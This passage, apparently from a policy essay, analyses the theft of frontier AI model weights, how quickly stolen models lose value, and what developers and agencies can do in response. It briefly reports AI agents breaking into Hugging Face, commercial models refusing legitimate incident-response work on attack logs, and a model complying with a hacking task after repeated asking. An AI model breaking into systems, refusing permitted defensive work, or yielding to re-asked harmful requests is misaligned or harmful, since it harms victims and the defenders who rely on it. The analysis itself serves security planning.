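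Technical defences tend to make the service worse for everyone. RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can use a model and looking for suspicious patterns across all accounts, since one distiller may control thousands. A developer can also check customers' identities before giving them full access. Each measure will sometimes block or slow honest customers. Those who depend on the model most heavily, such as a hospital network that sends it thousands of similar questions a day, are the most likely to look like distillers.

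### Controls that serve both aims

Despite these conflicts, most everyday security work doesn't require a developer to give up secrecy for reliability, since spies and saboteurs need much the same access. To detect tampering, RAND recommends keeping a trusted master copy of the software that protects the weights and frequently comparing it with what the machines are running. A mismatch may be a sign of a thief or of an engineer's mistake that would have caused trouble later.

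Patching is a partial exception, because installing a fix can mean restarting a machine. At its lowest level, RAND allows a month instead of the usual two weeks for software updates on systems that can't easily stop. By the middle level, a company has seven days to install critical security updates on the machines that serve customers. Spare capacity makes patching much easier, because a developer with two sites can move its customers to one while it updates the other. The second site adds a percentage point to the risk of theft in the first calculation, but it also lets the developer fix its software sooner. If faster patching cut *p* at each site from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, two sites would be about as safe as one slowly patched site.

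The most promising technology is confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while it is in use. As OpenAI described it, the weights would stay encrypted until they reached the AI chip, and the developer could choose which chips were able to decrypt them. Someone who stole the file from a storage system, or a technician at the cloud company, would get nothing usable. Each additional copy would therefore add less risk. If *p* fell to 0.1 percent, weights held at ten sites would have a 99 percent chance of staying secret for a year, the same as weights held at one unprotected site.

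In 2024 both OpenAI and RAND called the technology nascent. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but the researchers didn't consider it ready for production. OpenAI noted that versions for ordinary processors had had flaws. The technology has had two years to mature, but Thiergart and colleagues still list as an open question whether AI chips that meet their hardware security requirements will be available in time. Using it would also add risks, because a flaw in the chips would affect every site that used them, and no site could load the model if the system that distributes the keys failed.

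Even if confidential computing worked perfectly, it would do nothing against distillation, since the distiller receives only the model's answers. It also would not help a developer decide when to shut down. Both conflicts would remain, as would a smaller one over how quickly a spare site can obtain the weights.

The conflict between availability and secrecy matters most for a model that is among the most capable in the world and that many people rely on. An unreleased model has no customers, so its developer can keep it in one place and disconnect it as soon as it suspects an intrusion, though some research would be lost. An older model is less worth stealing, so the developer can run it at many sites. Whenever the developer has to disconnect its newest model, it could therefore move hospitals and banks to the older one, and they would get somewhat worse answers for a few hours. This wouldn't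 work for customers who need the newest model at all times, which may include the armed forces.

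## Whether anything can be restored after weights are stolen

Infrastructure operators plan for resilience because they accept that some attacks will succeed. When one does, the operator stops the damage from spreading, switches to spare equipment, restores the service and repairs the weakness the attacker used. This works because the operator has some control over how long the harm lasts. If attackers cut a town's power four times a year for ten hours each time, the town loses 40 hours of power a year. If the utility could restore power within an hour, the town would lose at most four, even if the attackers succeeded just as often.

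The harm from stolen weights lasts as long as the thief's copy is useful. The developer can't shorten that time by repairing its own machines, even at the 20 recoveries a day that SC Media's commentator expects, because repairs leave the thief's copy intact.

### What a developer can reset

If model weights are stolen, the developer can retrain or delete its own model, but the thief's copy will still work because it runs on any suitable computer without the developer's permission. A stolen password, by contrast, becomes useless once it is changed, because the system no longer accepts it. A burnt-out substation is expensive to rebuild, but rebuilding it gives the utility back what it had before.

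The one exception is when the thief took only an encrypted file. The developer can then encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy every copy of the old one. This makes the stolen file useless, provided the thief never obtained the old key and can't break the encryption.

Seizing the stolen copy is not much of a remedy either, because police could not show that it was the only one. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee describes how long it took to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks, at a cost of billions of dollars. Copies of weights would be harder to remove, since that equipment was hardware that people could find and disconnect.

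According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, which anyone can download, but possibly without any of the precautions a legitimate developer takes before release. An intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself. But if someone posts the weights online, strangers can copy them within hours, and then nobody, including the thief, can take them back.

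### How quickly stolen weights lose their value

The best reply to all this is that a stolen copy soon becomes outdated. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone could download from April 2026, scores 152. A copy of GPT-4 stolen at its release would therefore be nearly worthless now, even though the theft could not have been reversed.

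A thief gains only the stolen model's lead over the best open-weight model, which anyone can download for free. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that lead in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average, or six months if an open model must score strictly higher than the closed one to count as having caught up.

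For hacking, the most detailed comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks that each test a particular skill, and one from almost seven months earlier on longer attacks against simulated networks. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, includes a newer figure from October that puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

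Several findings suggest that the true lead is longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their makers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. Private tests may exaggerate the gap, according to the same analysis, because testers often use open models through outside companies that may run them badly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

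The lag also varies from one advance to the next. An open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, while the first capable open model that reasons at length before answering came four months after OpenAI's. A thief would most want Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made unusually large jumps in hacking ability, but AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open models will match them.

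Another problem with using the short lag to play down theft is that the lag may be short partly because of copying. The two House committees found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities they extracted from American models. If they are right, better defences against distillation would lengthen the lag, and stolen weights would then stay valuable for longer.

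### What follows if the lag is short

Suppose free models match each closed model a fixed number of months after its release. The thief's head start is then that lag plus the time left until release, or minus the time since release if the model is already on sale. The table gives the head start in months.

| Time of theft | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | 7 | 10 | 15 |
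| On the day of release | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Three months after release | 1 | 4 | 9 |

With a four-month lag, security that keeps a thief out for three months after release removes three-quarters of what the thief could have gained by stealing the model on its first day. A defence can therefore be worth paying for even if a determined state will eventually defeat it. A model also needs less security as it ages, provided that nobody can use its servers to reach a newer model.

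A developer can also recover part of its position by building a better model. In early 2026, the average gap between the best closed and open models was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A thief would have gained about that much, and the developer's next comparable improvement would have put it ahead of the thief again. This is the closest a developer can come to restoring what it lost, and it works only if the intruder is out of the network. If the thief can copy each new model, the developer pays for the research and never regains its lead.

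When a theft is discovered late, much of the time in which a response could help has already passed. In the theft imagined earlier, the developer noticed two months after the copying ended. If the model was new at the time and the lag was four months, the thief had already used half of the head start. That limits the harm still to come, but the thief had the two most valuable months undisturbed.

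### Why the harm can outlast the lead

A thief can use the model as soon as the copying ends, and some results of that use will last for years. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected companies, gives an idea of how many security flaws a head start can uncover. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The project claims to have found over 10,000. A thief with the same weights in April could have looked for the same flaws while they were still open, and used them to get into networks and hide there. Volt Typhoon's years inside American infrastructure suggest that such access could last much longer than the model's lead over other models.

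The thief can also remove the safeguards. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It could do this because the model ran on systems it oversaw, but nobody can ban someone who runs a stolen copy in a private data centre. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also gives little protection once others hold the weights. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model sometimes refused a hacking task, but it usually complied after the testers asked again a few times.

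The lag figures also leave out models that companies have withheld. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public test results, and it notes that leading companies do not always release their best ones. Those internal models are the ones that most worry The Cipher Brief's contributor. If a company withholds a model because it is dangerous, nobody has prepared for an outsider to have it, and the head start might be far longer than the table's figures.

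The thief can also train the stolen copy further, or use its answers to train a successor. Any methods the thief can infer from the weights will remain useful after the model is obsolete. At the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a method that halves the computing needed for a given result is equivalent to about eight months of progress. The advantage lasts until the thief would have found the method independently or read about it in a paper. However, weights probably reveal a model's design more clearly than how its developers trained it, so a thief who wanted the training methods would do better to steal documents.

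### Commercial loss, national advantage and misuse

The damage fades at different speeds for different victims, and the developer's commercial loss probably fades fastest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) find in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open-weight models can now do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic to more than $65 billion in annual revenue, so a developer already competes with cheap models that are nearly as good as its own. A thief also could not openly sell a stolen model to American companies without inviting a lawsuit. A rival that used the weights to improve its own products would do more damage, since customers who left might not come back when the developer released something better.

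The loss of national advantage can last longer. Just Security's article on distillation treats the harm to the country as more fundamental than the harm to companies, because Chinese laboratories may pass the abilities they gain to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, describes letters that Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, sent to five companies in the autumn of 2026. Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click by stealing an advanced model's weights.

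For released models, that is true only for a while, because a single theft would close the gap until the next American model. The theft would not give China more chips to build a successor. But a few months of parity may be enough for an intelligence service to break into networks it could not enter before, or for engineers to finish a design, and China would keep those gains after the model is no longer among the best.

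The risk of misuse is the slowest to fade, and the time free models take to catch up with a stolen one is a poor guide to how long it lasts. When they catch up, the thief loses the head start, but the abilities remain as dangerous as before and more people have them. Fixing the flaws that the stolen model can find reduces the danger. If hospitals need a year to do this and free models catch up after six months, every criminal who can run a model, rather than one thief, can threaten the hospitals for the remaining six months.

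Repair is often slow. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open-weight models who said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six Firefox versions, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. GLM-5.3 was then half a year behind the best closed models in hacking, so a model can still do harm when much better ones exist.

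### What a response can still achieve

Nobody has publicly tested a response to the theft of frontier weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025, so the leaks that RAND counted in 2024 apparently don't meet the report's standard. This section therefore relies on evidence from other kinds of intrusion.

The first job is to find out how the thief got in. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's response team used AI agents to go through the recorded actions, pick out traces that would reveal the same attacker elsewhere, and list the affected credentials. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the team first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also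 kept the evidence away from other companies.

CISA's incident responders are well suited to this work, though they too would need a model they could run themselves, and they might hesitate to rely on a Chinese one. They would also have to resist the habit of wiping the affected machines and reinstalling everything. That is often the quickest way to restore service after an outage, but it may destroy the only record of what the thief copied.

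Stopping further copying still matters after the developer discovers the theft. If the copy is incomplete, cutting the connection may save most of the secret. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. If the thief already has all the weights, closing the route protects the next model and any methods not yet stolen. Infrastructure bodies can also help here, because removing a spy from a network is much like removing a saboteur.

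They are probably best equipped to warn likely victims. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without safeguards. A theft gives at least one attacker those abilities before that time is up. CISA already has contacts with hospitals, utilities and software companies, and could tell them which kinds of attack to expect. The developer could give them access to the stolen model, so they could use it to search for the flaws the thief would find, as Glasswing's partners did.

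To give a useful warning, an infrastructure agency needs prompt notice of the theft, knowledge of what the model can do, and a developer willing to let others hear about it. It may lack any of these. CAISI tests models' hacking abilities and could tell the agency what the model can do. As for prompt notice, Alper reports that Khanna had to ask the companies for data on known attempts to steal their weights, which suggests that Congress was not getting it routinely. Warnings would also do less against a foreign army that used the model for its own planning, because there would be no particular victim to warn.

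Denying the thief computing power is mostly a job for bodies other than CISA, which has no authority over chip exports and little experience of judging who should be allowed to rent a computer. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, and cloud companies can refuse customers they suspect of running stolen models. These measures would hinder a criminal group that had to rent machines. A state with its own data centres needs only a small part of them to query one model, so a chip shortage would limit how many copies it could run and how quickly it could train a successor. Renting also gets round hardware controls, as Shenzhen University showed when it used Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud.

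The Justice Department handles prosecution, which can work against insiders who stay within reach of American courts and may deter others. A foreign intelligence officer is unlikely to come to trial, so the government would have to rely on sanctions or on trade restrictions against whoever profits from the theft. The two House committees recommend penalties for illicit extraction, but a foreign government may accept them if it wanted the model badly enough. Investigators and responders may also disagree about when to cut off an intruder. The FBI may want to watch for a few more days to learn who sent them, while the developer wants to disconnect them before they take more data.
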